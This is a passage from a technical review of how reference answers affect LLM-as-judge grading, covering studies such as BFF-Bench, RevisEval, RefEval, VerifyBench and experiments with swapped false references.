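Krumdick and colleagues chose BFF-Bench questions to have unambiguous answers, which is where a reference should help most. Some of the questions are less clear-cut, though. For example, good answers about the difference between a contingent liability and a provision could vary in what they include. In a conversation about types of pension plan, one annotator marked GPT-4o's second answer correct and the other two were not sure. Removing such cases makes the labels more reliable, but also removes some of the answers that would be hardest for a judge to compare with a reference.

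*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested both kinds of task with three judges of very different prices. It reports *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of faulty answers a judge flags and the share of sound answers it does not flag, so chance is 0.5. On questions with a single answer, balanced accuracy was 0.919 with a reference and 0.645 with neither a reference nor the source material. Kumar and colleagues consider part of this gain mechanical, presumably because a judge can match a short answer to the reference without knowing the subject.

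On news summaries, a correct reference summary did not help the judge. Its balanced accuracy was 0.552 with only the reference and 0.565 with neither the reference nor the original article. The judge also did worse with both than with the article alone, and adding the reference cancelled 82% of the improvement in precision (the share of the judge's complaints that were justified) that came from the article. A sound summary can include facts that the reference leaves out, and a judge that treats the reference as complete may flag them as errors. The results from BFF-Bench should therefore not be extended to advice, summaries or other tasks with many acceptable answers.

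### Stronger judges

The judges in the finance study are old. GPT-4o, the strongest, failed about 61 of the 200 questions, and the best models of 2026 would probably fail far fewer. Expert references for these questions would then help less. But developers also use judges to evaluate new models on harder questions, which the judges may be unable to answer correctly.

More recent work suggests that a judge's ability to answer questions is still linked to how well it grades them. Remeli and Hardt's judge ranked models least accurately on SimpleQA, where it could answer very few of the questions itself. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested both parts of the argument in three languages by measuring what each judge knew about the task, then changing whether the prompt contained a reference and where it appeared. "Too generous"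 refers to the error that Krumdick and colleagues found, where judges without references accepted incorrect answers.

A stronger judge may also be more likely to grade by its own answer instead of the reference, the failure that Lee and colleagues studied. That would help when the reference is wrong but could cause grading errors when it is right.

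## References written by language models when no expert reference exists

The analysts who built BFF-Bench spent about an hour on each question. A developer without the budget for this can have the judge or a stronger model write the reference answers, or can skip references and use a small set of human labels to correct the judge's average score.

### The judge answers first

References that a judge model writes itself are the cheapest option, but they can be wrong. More than a third of the references GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench in 2023 were faulty, and GPT-4o's own references didn't help it grade answers to finance questions it couldn't answer itself. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured the benefit and harm of self-written references with 11 judges and thousands of candidate answers.

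Three models (Ministral 8B and two sizes of Llama 3.1) wrote candidate answers to questions from seven datasets. The largest dataset was MMLU Pro, which has multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. The sample of 1,400 questions gave 4,200 candidate answers. The judges, which included Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B, answered the same questions and then marked each candidate answer correct or incorrect.

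Lin and colleagues adapted two of the prompts that Zheng and colleagues had tested on only 20 judgments each. The baseline was the reasoning-first prompt. The other prompt gave nearly the same instructions but added a reference answer that the grading model had written itself.

Lin and colleagues sorted the results by whether the judge and the candidate had each answered the question correctly. With the baseline prompt, the judges tended to accept answers. On MMLU Pro, the share they marked correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the true share. They therefore graded correct answers well, even on questions they had got wrong themselves, but graded incorrect answers poorly.

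The self-written reference changed this most where the judge knew the answer and the candidate was wrong. In that group, the judges' F1 scores on MMLU Pro rose from 0.46–0.75 to 0.78–0.97. Every rejection in the group is justified, so if F1 measures how well a judge detects wrong answers, it depends only on the share *r* that the judge catches:

F1 = 2r / (1 + r)

On that reading, the judges caught 30–60% of the wrong answers without the reference and 64–94% with it. They already knew enough to reject these answers, and the baseline prompt told them to solve the problem first, so most of the improvement must come from having an answer that the candidate had not influenced.

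When the judge's own reference answer was wrong, its grading got worse because it penalised correct answers that differed from the reference. This happened even though the prompt didn't describe the reference as correct and instructed the judge to solve the problem again.

### When the trade pays

Suppose a judge answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. A self-written reference raises its rate of catching wrong answers from 50% to 90% on questions it knows. On questions it doesn't know, the reference lowers its rate of accepting correct answers from 90% to 30%. These rates are invented, and for simplicity the reference has no effect on the remaining answers. Here is the change in the number of correct verdicts for a weaker candidate and a stronger one:

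| | Candidate with 50 correct answers | Candidate with 85 correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right, candidate wrong | 25 answers, +10 verdicts | 5 answers, +2 verdicts |
| Judge wrong, candidate right | 5 answers, −3 verdicts | 20 answers, −12 verdicts |
| Net change | +7 | −10 |

The same judge with the same references grades the weaker candidate more accurately and the stronger one less accurately. The table's two groups are the questions only the judge got right and the questions only the candidate got right. Their sizes always differ by the judge's lead over the candidate (25 − 5 = 70 − 50), because the questions both got right cancel out. If the judge and the candidate are equally accurate, the groups are the same size, and the reference helps only if its gain per answer in the first group is larger than its loss per answer in the second.

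On MMLU Pro, self-written references improved the overall results of judges that answered more than half of the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues caution that this threshold will vary between datasets. It should also vary with the candidates. Lin and colleagues chose relatively weak models as candidates and stronger ones as judges, which is the favourable case for self-written references. A developer using an older judge to grade a new model would need a higher threshold.

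Self-written references make it easier to choose a judge. On MMLU Pro, the correlation between a judge answering a question correctly and grading an answer to it correctly rose from 0.13–0.29 to 0.41–0.59 when judges wrote their own references, adjusting for whether the candidate was right. A developer can therefore look for a judge that scores well on similar questions. The higher correlation also means that a judge that answers a question wrong is more likely to grade other answers to it wrong.

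In Lin and colleagues' tests on the MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena datasets, the judge model decided which of two chatbot answers was better, then used its own verdict as the reference for grading another model's verdict. These tests provide limited evidence about open-ended questions because they did not examine whether an essay or piece of advice written by the judge is a good standard for grading another one.

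### References adapted to the candidate

A good answer to an open-ended question may have little in common with an equally good reference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RevisEval*, tried to solve this by having a model correct and improve the candidate answer, then using the revised text as the reference. For pairwise comparison, the model revised one of the two answers, chosen at random, and could consult the other.

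In one of their examples, the task is to put the words "happy" and "joyful" in the correct word group. The first candidate answered "Happy -> Emotions" and the second answered "Emotions". GPT-4 itself answered that the words are synonyms. With that answer as the reference, GPT-4 criticised both candidates for not mentioning synonyms and chose the first, which had left out "joyful". GPT-4 correctly chose the second when given the adapted reference, "Emotions".

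GPT-4 agreed with human preferences 74.9% of the time with no reference, 76.4% with its own direct answer as the reference and 78.1% with the adapted reference, averaged over three test sets. The direct answer did slightly better than the adapted reference on LLMBar (79.9% against 79.0%), where one answer in each pair follows the instruction and the other doesn't. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because LLMBar's instructions tend to have a single right answer.

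The method also loses the main advantage of a separate query, because the model sees the candidate answers while it writes the reference. If the model misses a false claim in a candidate answer, the claim may stay in the revised reference, and the judge will then find that the two agree.

### A stronger model writes the reference

A reference answer from a more capable model can give a judge new facts, unlike the judge's own answer. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* tested this with 11 open models as judges, from Mistral 7B to Qwen 2.5 72B, using references written by GPT-4o. The judges had to choose the better answer in each of 1,385 pairs from five datasets with human preference labels. The datasets cover instruction following, conversation, summarisation and tasks such as rewriting and extraction. Each judge saw every pair in both orders.

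The researchers suspected that earlier prompts had supplied a reference without explaining how to use it, so they wrote two new ones:

- *RefEval* describes the reference as effective and factually correct. It tells the judge to check the facts in each answer against the reference, to see how the reference meets the instruction, and to compare how closely each answer matches it. It discourages content that goes beyond the reference.
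- *RefMatch* tells the judge to choose the answer that is more similar to the reference. The judge must first work out which parts of the reference are essential to the instruction.

The average accuracy of the 11 judges was:

| Prompt | Author of the reference | All five datasets | LLMBar-Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar's basic prompt | None | 72.3% | 61.7% |
| The researchers' own prompt without a reference | None | 73.7% | 67.8% |
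| LLMBar's reference prompt | The judge | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| LLMBar's reference prompt | GPT-4o | 74.0% | 66.3% |
| HREF's reference prompt | GPT-4o | 74.8% | 62.3% |
| RefMatch | GPT-4o | 77.7% | 74.1% |
| RefEval | GPT-4o | 79.1% | 74.9% |

The researchers report that RefEval gains 6.8 points over LLMBar's basic prompt, but RefEval also has better general instructions than that prompt. RefEval beats the researchers' own prompt without a reference, which contains most of the same instructions, by 5.4 points. This smaller gain is a fairer estimate of what the reference and the guidance on using it contribute together.

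The judge's prompt seems to matter more than which model wrote the references. Replacing the judge's own references with GPT-4o's raised accuracy by only 0.7 points when the judge used LLMBar's reference prompt. Switching from that prompt to RefEval, while keeping the GPT-4o references, raised accuracy by 5.1 points.

Weak judges gained the most. RefEval raised Mistral 7B from 61.2% to 69.6% and Mistral Nemo from 63.7% to 73.2%, compared with the researchers' own prompt without a reference. Llama 3.1 70B hardly changed (85.6% to 85.9%), and Qwen 2.5 14B did slightly worse (83.3% to 82.4%). All 11 judges date from 2024 or earlier, so judges from 2026 may gain little from references of GPT-4o's quality on similar tasks.

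### How good the reference has to be

References from weaker models still helped a little. On four of the datasets, Llama 3.1 70B scored 83.2% without a reference, 83.4% with references from the much smaller Tulu 2 7B, and 85.6% with references from GPT-4o. Wrong references seriously harmed grading in the finance study, but those errors were deliberate. Many of the tasks here concern following instructions, so even a mediocre reference can show what a suitable answer looks like. The averages could still hide harm on questions where the weak model got its facts wrong.

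Using several references also helped a little. When the judges graded each pair with references from different leading models and took a majority vote, three references raised accuracy from 81.4% to 82.2%, and five raised it to 82.3%.

To test whether stronger judges benefit from better references, the researchers had an expert correct some of GPT-4o's references for LLMBar-Adversarial without seeing the candidate answers. With the corrected references, GPT-4o's accuracy under RefEval rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, and Llama 3.1 70B's rose from 82.8% to 84.6%.

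This test is small and somewhat biased in favour of the corrections. The expert revised only 23 references, all for pairs that GPT-4o had judged wrongly, so any verdict it changed on those pairs was likely to be an improvement. An increase of 1.6 points is about five of the 319 pairs. The bias affects the other judges' results less, because the researchers didn't choose the pairs by those judges' mistakes.

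### Training on the judge's verdicts

The researchers also used RefEval to train two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. DeepSeek-V3 wrote reference answers to about 60,000 instructions for around $40 in total. Each small model first learned to imitate these references. It then wrote five new answers to each instruction and judged all ten pairs of answers itself, with the reference in the prompt. The final training step made the model more likely to produce the answer it had ranked best and less likely to produce the one ranked worst.

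For comparison, the researchers repeated the second stage without references in the judge's prompt, and again with ROUGE, a word-counting measure similar to BLEU. On both benchmarks, a language model compares the trained model's answers with GPT-4's, and higher scores are better:

| Training | Llama: AlpacaEval | Llama: Arena-Hard | Qwen: AlpacaEval | Qwen: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the above | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
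| Imitation only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Imitation, then ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Imitation, then own verdicts without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Imitation, then own verdicts with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

Adding references to the judge's prompt raised scores by 2.3 to 5.6 points, though the margins of error overlap for the smallest gain. Most of the improvement came from other steps. Of the 48.1 points Llama gained on AlpacaEval, 28.9 came from imitating DeepSeek-V3, 13.6 from training on its own verdicts and 5.6 from the references. The final models did about as well as models trained with ArmoRM, a reward model other developers built from preference data.

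The benefit varies widely. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the references for Llama instead, adding them to the judge's prompt produced a gain of 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard.

The scores also don't measure accuracy directly. GPT-4 Turbo judged AlpacaEval and GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard, so a model could have raised its scores by learning to write in a style these judges rate highly. Both models gained substantially from references on coding and mathematics, which suggests that the references helped with correctness. But training on ROUGE, which can't check facts, still raised Llama's Arena-Hard score by 9.9 points over imitation alone.

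### Matching the style of a polished reference

The researchers describe RefMatch as a "semantic and stylistic matcher". If style counts, a well-written reference could bring back the preference for polish that the reference was meant to correct. Suppose GPT-4o answers the question about cold winters with neat headings and a vivid comparison. The polished candidate that wrongly says the Earth is farthest from the Sun in January would resemble this reference in nearly every respect, while the short, correct candidate would look quite different.

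RefMatch's rules offer some protection, because matching words or format don't count unless the answer also meets the instruction's requirements. But the rules don't cover factual errors, so the judge has to decide how much one false sentence reduces the similarity. RefEval explicitly requires the judge to mark down factual errors.

In each of the 319 pairs in LLMBar-Adversarial, the worse answer has some superficial appeal, such as an engaging tone or better formatting. RefMatch raised the judges' average accuracy on these pairs from 67.8% to 74.1%, so it didn't make them more vulnerable to this kind of polish. However, the worse answers also fail to follow the instruction, so they differ from a good reference in content as well as style. LLMBar-Adversarial wasn't designed to test smaller errors, such as one wrong fact in an answer about winter that follows the instruction and differs from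 the reference in a single sentence.

The results are less favourable when GPT-4o judges with references it wrote itself. Its average accuracy was 84.6% with RefMatch, 87.6% with RefEval and 86.9% with LLMBar's basic prompt and no reference. A strong judge is apparently less accurate when it has to choose the answer most similar to a reference. The judge may have been influenced by similarities in style, and it may also have rejected good answers that took a different approach from its own.

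Rewriting each reference in plain prose, without changing its facts, would separate the two explanations. If the verdicts shifted towards plainer answers, style was influencing them. RefEval needs the same test, since its judge also rates how closely an answer matches a reference described as natural and helpful. A developer can reduce the risk by giving the judge a bare list of facts as the reference, because a list has little style to match.

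### Correcting the average with human labels

A developer who only needs to know how often a model is right can accept some wrong verdicts and correct the total. Without a correction, even an accurate judge can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its answers serve as the references. A model that gets all 100 right matches the judge on only 80, so it scores 80. A less accurate model that gets those same 80 right, plus ten of the rest, also matches the judge on the ten it gets wrong, so it scores 90 and ranks higher.

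The usual debiasing formula is:

corrected score = judge's pass rate on the unlabelled answers + (human pass rate − judge's pass rate on the labelled answers)

Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 unlabelled answers. On another 100 answers, people pass 75 and the judge passes 82. The corrected score is 80 + (75 − 82) = 73%. This removes the judge's average bias, but having only 100 labels limits the correction's precision. A refined version gives the judge less weight when it agrees poorly with people, so in theory the corrected score is never less precise than one based on the human labels alone.

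*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves in two steps that a judge no more accurate than the model can save at most half of these labels. The first step uses a standard statistical bound to show that no unbiased method working from these scores can do better than

labels needed with the judge / labels needed without it = 1 − ρ²

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. This holds however many extra answers the judge grades. A perfect correlation would make the labels almost unnecessary, and a correlation of zero would make the judge useless.

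The second step shows that ρ² can't exceed one half for such a judge, because it makes at least as many mistakes as it is trying to find. Suppose both are right 80% of the time. The most helpful way for the judge to make its 20 mistakes per 100 answers is to catch every wrong answer and reject 20 correct ones:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 60 | 20 |
| Answer is wrong | 0 | 20 |

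Every accepted answer is now right, but a rejected answer is equally likely to be right or wrong. Uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p* can be measured by its variance, p(1 − p). Before the judge's verdict, the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 per answer. After the verdict, it is zero for the 60 accepted answers and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the 40 rejected ones, an average of 0.10. The ratio is 0.10 / 0.16 = 0.625, so an evaluation that would need 1,000 human labels without the judge still needs 625 with it.

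For any shared error rate *e*, the judge in this best case rejects a share 2e of the answers, and the ratio is

(2e × 0.25) / (e(1 − e)) = 1 / (2(1 − e))

This falls towards one half, but never reaches it, as the error rate approaches zero. The full proof covers the other ways the judge's errors could be distributed, including those of less accurate judges, and shows that none saves more than half the labels.

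Real savings are often smaller. The researchers calculated the best possible saving for several judges on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test, using each judge's own answers as the key. The saving exceeded half of the labels only when strong judges graded Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's saving came close to half for some models but never reached it.

A trustworthy reference can make judging much easier than answering, in which case the limit doesn't apply. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the theoretical maximum saving rises from a factor of two to four. Sampling each subject separately may also help, because a judge that is weaker overall can be stronger in some subjects. In the MMLU experiments, however, this rarely raised the savings above a factor of two.

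Correcting the judge's average score doesn't correct its individual verdicts, so the method can't fix the rewards that the judge gives to answers in training. It also needs new labels for each model, because a judge may score one model too high and another too low. Suppose a precise score for one model takes 1,000 labels without a judge. A judge that is no more accurate than the models it grades can at most halve that number, so evaluating 20 models would still take at least 10,000 labels. A single set of 1,000 checked references would work for all 20 models if the judge can correctly identify which answers agree with them.

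## Whether the judge can tell that an answer agrees with the reference

A judge can misgrade an answer even when it has a correct reference. It may not recognise that an answer worded differently from the reference means the same thing, or it may follow its own belief instead of the reference.

### What counts as the same answer

To decide what counts as agreement, Lee and colleagues used a common grading prompt that OpenAI wrote for SimpleQA, its benchmark of short factual questions. Most of the prompt consists of examples. If the reference names Barack Obama's children as Malia and Sasha, an answer that names only Malia is incorrect, and so is one that adds a third child called Susan. If the reference gives a paper's citations as "120k", the judge should accept 124k and 115k, which round to the same figure, reject 113k, and mark "around 100k" as not attempted.

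Even these rules conflict. The prompt gives "1.75" as an acceptable answer for a height when the reference is "1.73 m", to show that an answer may leave out the unit. But under the prompt's rounding rule, 1.75 should be marked wrong.

### Two sets of answers to compare

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, measured how often judges correctly decide whether an answer agrees with a reference. They were interested in training reasoning models, where the reward often depends on whether the final answer matches.

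The questions and reference answers come from 41 sources in mathematics, logic and general reasoning, and 22 models answered the questions. At least two people labelled each model answer as correct or incorrect, and a more experienced annotator settled disagreements. The ordinary set has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect model answer, so guessing would score 50%. The questions are divided equally among four answer types: numbers, mathematical expressions, multiple choice and short text. Proofs and open-ended questions are excluded.

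For the hard set, 18 open models wrote about 1.45 million answers and five judges graded them. Yan and colleagues sampled answers on which the judges had split three to two, had people label them, and kept 1,000, of which 709 were wrong.

The prompt instructed the judge to compare only the final results, to ignore differences in units, rounding and form, and not to check the answer for itself. Some of the results were:

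| Judge | Ordinary set | Ordinary set, no reference | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9% | not tested | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 78.9% | 71.8% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | not tested | 72.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3% | 75.0% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 62.1% | 51.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.1% | 64.1% | 43.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.2% | 44.5% | 25.6% |

Without the reference, 11 of the 12 judges tested did between 5.6 and 19 points worse. The exception, Llama 3.2 1B, did no better than guessing with or without it. Llama 3.3 70B gained 8 points from the reference, while the far smaller Qwen3-1.7B gained 19, so the benefit doesn't simply grow with the size of the judge.

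The hard-set scores are easy to misread because a judge that rejected every answer would score 70.9%, more than Llama 3.3 70B and nearly as much as GPT-4o. Math-Verify, a program that compares answers by fixed rules, scored higher on the hard set (76.0%) than on the ordinary one (67.0%), probably because it rejects any answer it can't match.

The five judges used to pick the hard answers are also at a disadvantage on them. When they split three to two, at most three can be right, so their average accuracy can't exceed 60%. Their published scores average 61%, perhaps because some verdicts changed on a second run. Llama 3.3 70B was one of the five, so its score of 54.7% partly reflects how Yan and colleagues chose the answers.

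The paper's text gives 72.4% as the best score on the hard set, but its results table shows 87.9% for both gpt-oss-120b and CompassVerifier-32B, which was trained for this kind of comparison. Strong judges can therefore resolve most of these cases.

### Equations, signs and half-answers

Accuracy on the ordinary set depended on the form of the answer. GPT-4o correctly judged 94.8% of numerical answers, 90.2% of expressions, 87.1% of answers that listed several values in no particular order, and 78.1% of equations. Yan and colleagues found that judges often rejected correct values because they were in a different order from the reference, or a correct formula because it wasn't simplified.

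One question asks for the smallest possible eccentricity of a hyperbola. The reference is (√5 + 1)/2 and the candidate answered √((3 + √5)/2). These look different, but squaring the reference gives

(5 + 2√5 + 1)/4 = (3 + √5)/2

so the two are equal. A gpt-oss judge worked this out and accepted the answer, but the human label is "incorrect". The label looks like a mistake, so some of the remaining errors on the ordinary set may belong to the annotators.

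Other disagreements depend on convention, such as whether a difference can be negative. One question is about the difference between the five apples Zoe picks and the six she leaves on the tree. The reference answer is 1, and the candidate calculated 5 − 6 = −1. The judge rejected this answer, but the annotators accepted it.

Partial answers are harder to grade. In one puzzle, three lions are yellow and the question asks for the colour of Lily, who is also a lion. A candidate answered that Lily might be yellow but that her colour isn't stated in the text. The annotators accepted this answer, but the judge did not. In a similar puzzle, the annotators rejected a candidate that declined to name any colour. The reference contains only the word "yellow", so a judge can't infer from it which partial answers the annotators would accept.

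A judge can also easily miss that an answer is incomplete. One task in the hard set was to sort 19 words alphabetically, and the candidate answer left out "cortex" and "foot". The remaining 17 words are in the right order, so a judge that skims the list could easily accept it.

### A small model trained to compare

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) tested in *BERT-as-a-Judge* whether comparing an answer with the reference requires a large language model. They collected answers from 36 models on 15 tasks and graded them in several ways. The simplest was a program that looks for "Final answer:" and matches what follows against the reference. Such a program has trouble recognizing that answers like "2.00" and "2$" agree.

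They also trained a small *encoder*, a model that classifies text instead of writing it, on about a million answers labelled as correct or incorrect. It has 210 million parameters, against 12 billion and 14 billion for the two prompted judges in this table:

| Task | Text matching | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science) | 89.0% | 99.4% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
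| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.4% | 98.6% | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 73.3% | 94.1% | 93.6% | 93.7% |
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 72.3% | 81.1% | 81.1% | 89.3% |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 77.0% | 92.5% | 89.5% | 88.2% |

Errors in text matching can distort a leaderboard. Llama 3 70B lost 30 points on open mathematics questions, almost entirely because the text-matching program couldn't find its final answer. On multiple-choice tasks, Qwen3 32B fell nearly 18 places out of 36.

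Training also raised the accuracy of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge on ARC-Challenge from 50.2% to 98.1%. Even a small model therefore seems able to learn to compare a short answer with a reference. But general training as a judge may not be enough. JudgeLM's largest version, whose training included reference answers, matched only 44.3% of the labels on GSM8K. It gives scores from 1 to 10, and Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues counted anything above 5 as a pass, so an unsuitable cutoff may partly explain the result.

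Another language model, Nemotron, labelled both the training and test data, so the encoder was tested on how well it matched the model it had been trained to match. Nemotron's labels agreed with people's in 97.5% of 3,212 checks. Differences of a point or two between the best judges are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another.

### Longer answers

Longer answers leave more room for disagreement. In an early test, Badshah and Sajjad (*Reference-Guided Verdict*, 2024) had Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B answer 100 questions from each of three datasets in their own words. The same models then judged all the answers against references, and three graduate students graded them too.

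Agreement (kappa) between a single judge and the majority of the three students was 0.69 to 0.93 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.71 to 0.90 on HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts. It was lower on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, at 0.63 to 0.78. The students also found TruthfulQA harder to grade: all three agreed on 82–86% of its answers, against 93–99% on the other datasets.

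One question asked for Neil Armstrong's exact words on the Moon. The students accepted a quotation with "one small step for man", but the judges rejected it because the full version has "a man". Badshah and Sajjad agree with the judges. That seems fair if "exact" is meant literally, but an evaluator testing general knowledge might prefer the students' verdict.

Badshah and Sajjad also found that judges could accurately grade answers to questions they had answered wrongly. They concluded that a model can keep its grading separate from its own answer when it has a reference. But they assumed the references were correct, so their experiment couldn't show what happens when a judge has good reason to think the reference is false.

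### Swapping in a false reference

Lee and colleagues tested this by replacing correct references with false ones. They took 1,000 questions each from SciQ (school science), NQ-Open (questions people typed into Google) and PopQA (mostly about people), and 452 from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time.

*Random swaps* used another answer of the same kind from the same dataset, so a person replaced a person and a number replaced a number. For *plausible swaps*, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, which was kept only if all 13 judges in the study marked it wrong. One plausible swap changed the answer to a question about what makes up Iceland from "volcanoes" to "glaciers".

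GPT-4o then wrote a candidate answer to match each reference. This gives four pairings of reference and candidate. The prompt defined correctness by the reference, so an ideal judge would follow even a false one. GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ was:

| Reference | Candidate | Required verdict | Random swaps | Plausible swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (volcanoes) | Original | Correct | 96.3% | 99.1% |
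| Original | False (glaciers) | Incorrect | 97.6% | 99.0% |
| False | Original | Incorrect | 85.5% | 93.7% |
| False | False | Correct | 14.0% | 60.5% |

GPT-4o usually rejected an answer that matched a random false reference, although it only had to notice that the two agreed.

To compare judges, Lee and colleagues average the two pairings for each kind of reference and subtract:

accuracy gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with false references

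A judge that always follows the reference has a gap of zero. For GPT-4o with random swaps, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, a gap of 48.7 points. (The first two pairings in the table average 97.0%, not 98.5%, but this hardly affects the result.) The gaps for eight of the 13 judges were:

| Judge | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | NQ-Open, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8 | 13.2 | 3.5 |
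| Qwen 2.5 72B | 57.6 | 15.7 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 49.3 | 19.1 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.1 | 16.4 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | 40.0 | 10.4 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 13.8 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The random swaps are often absurd. In one, Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* is Bing Russell, an American actor. A human marker who saw this in an answer key would assume a misprint, so it isn't obvious that a judge should follow the reference.

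The plausible swaps are closer to the mistakes a real reference might contain, and most judges followed them much better than the absurd ones. On PopQA and FreshQA, only GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had gaps above 2.5 points. Still, GPT-4o rejected about 40% of the SciQ answers that matched a plausible false reference.

### Two ways to score 50%

A judge that ignored the reference and graded by its own correct belief would misgrade both pairings with a false reference and score 0%. Most judges scored around 50% on SciQ with random swaps, and two nearly opposite habits can produce that score.

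GPT-4o rejected true answers because they didn't match the reference, and usually rejected false answers that did match, presumably because they were false. In effect, it required an answer to be both true and in agreement with the reference. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model scored 58.3%. It accepted 92.7% of the false answers that matched the reference and 76.0% of the true answers that contradicted it, so in effect either truth or agreement was usually enough.

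When a reference is wrong, GPT-4o tends to reject good answers, while the small Qwen3 model tends to accept bad ones. The accuracy gap is similar for both, so an evaluator would need to know which error a judge tends to make.

### Evidence that belief is the cause

Several results suggest that judges depart from the reference because they believe it is false:

- *Stable and changing facts.* On FreshQA, the gap was larger for facts that never change than for fast-changing ones, about which a judge is likely to be less sure.
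- *Famous names.* Replacing a person in the reference with someone famous caused a larger gap than using someone obscure. A judge probably knows enough about Dwayne Johnson to be sure that he didn't play the Elephant Man.
- *Written reasoning.* Lee and colleagues read 50 explanations from cases where GPT-4o had graded correctly until it was asked to reason first. In all 50, it appealed to its own knowledge to overrule the reference. Because they selected cases in which reasoning had done harm, this isn't the rate for all errors.
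- *The judge's own answer.* When a judge's answer to a question differed from the original reference, Lee and colleagues used that answer as the swapped reference. On NQ-Open, the gap almost disappeared.

Lee and colleagues infer from the last test that judges can follow the instructions when the reference agrees with what they believe. But the test also suggests that the problem is limited, because the judges did almost equally well with the original reference, which here contradicted their own answer. They seem able to follow a reference that differs from their answer if they aren't confident that the reference is wrong. This fits the finance results, where expert references greatly improved GPT-4o's grading on questions it had answered incorrectly.

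A judge may therefore follow a correct reference on an obscure question but not on a subject where the judge is confidently mistaken. The random swaps clearly show that judges can fail to follow a reference, but they don't show how often this happens when the reference is correct.

### Telling the judge to follow the reference

Lee and colleagues tried four changes to GPT-4o's prompt. The *direct* prompt says that the reference may differ from the judge's own knowledge and that the judge must use only the reference. The *examples* prompt includes solved cases with swapped references. The *reasoning* prompt asks for an explanation before the verdict, and the last version takes a majority vote over several such explanations. The accuracy gaps were:

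| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Direct | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Examples | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Reasoning | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Reasoning with a majority vote | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

The direct instruction reduced the gap but didn't close it. Reasoning helped with plausible swaps on all four datasets, but on SciQ it made GPT-4o more likely to overrule the absurd ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes the judge rely more on its own beliefs when the conflict is large.

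The plausible columns are more relevant to an evaluator worried about ordinary mistakes in references. In those columns, reasoning with a majority vote removed nearly half of the gap on SciQ and most of it on PopQA.

The instructions can also push a judge the other way. On TruthfulQA, Badshah and Sajjad tried a prompt that told judges to count an answer as true only if it was literally true of the real world. The judges' kappas with the students' grades fell from 0.72 to 0.56 for Mistral 7B, from 0.68 to 0.62 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.77 to 0.66 for Llama 3.1 70B. But just removing the request for an explanation lowered them by similar amounts, and each figure is based on only 100 answers, so the instruction about literal truth may not have caused the drop.

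### Whether stronger judges solve the problem

Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capacity doesn't remove the weakness, which they call a fundamental limitation of current judges. Their results support this for larger models that answer without reasoning. On SciQ with random swaps, the gap grew from 42.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 to 49.3 for the 32-billion version and 57.6 for the 72-billion version. A larger model contains more scientific knowledge that can conflict with a false reference.

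The conclusion doesn't hold for all judges. GPT-5, the newest judge tested, never had a gap above 2.8 points on any dataset. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B cut the gap from 49.3 points to 13.8 on SciQ and from 13.0 to 1.9 on PopQA. Size did help the reasoning models, since the 4-billion-parameter version still had a gap of 40.0 points on SciQ.

It isn't clear why GPT-5 did so well, since it differs from GPT-4o in age and training as well as in reasoning. Prompting GPT-4o to reason made it worse on the absurd SciQ swaps, so written reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Training a model to reason may have a different effect from prompting an older model to do so. Whatever the cause, the risk of misjudging whether an answer agrees with the reference is greater with a cheap judge without reasoning than with a recent reasoning model.

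### Obeying or overriding

GPT-5's result counts as a success because the experiment rewards judges for following the reference. If a reference on a real benchmark were wrong, following it would cause the kind of grading errors that the finance study measured.

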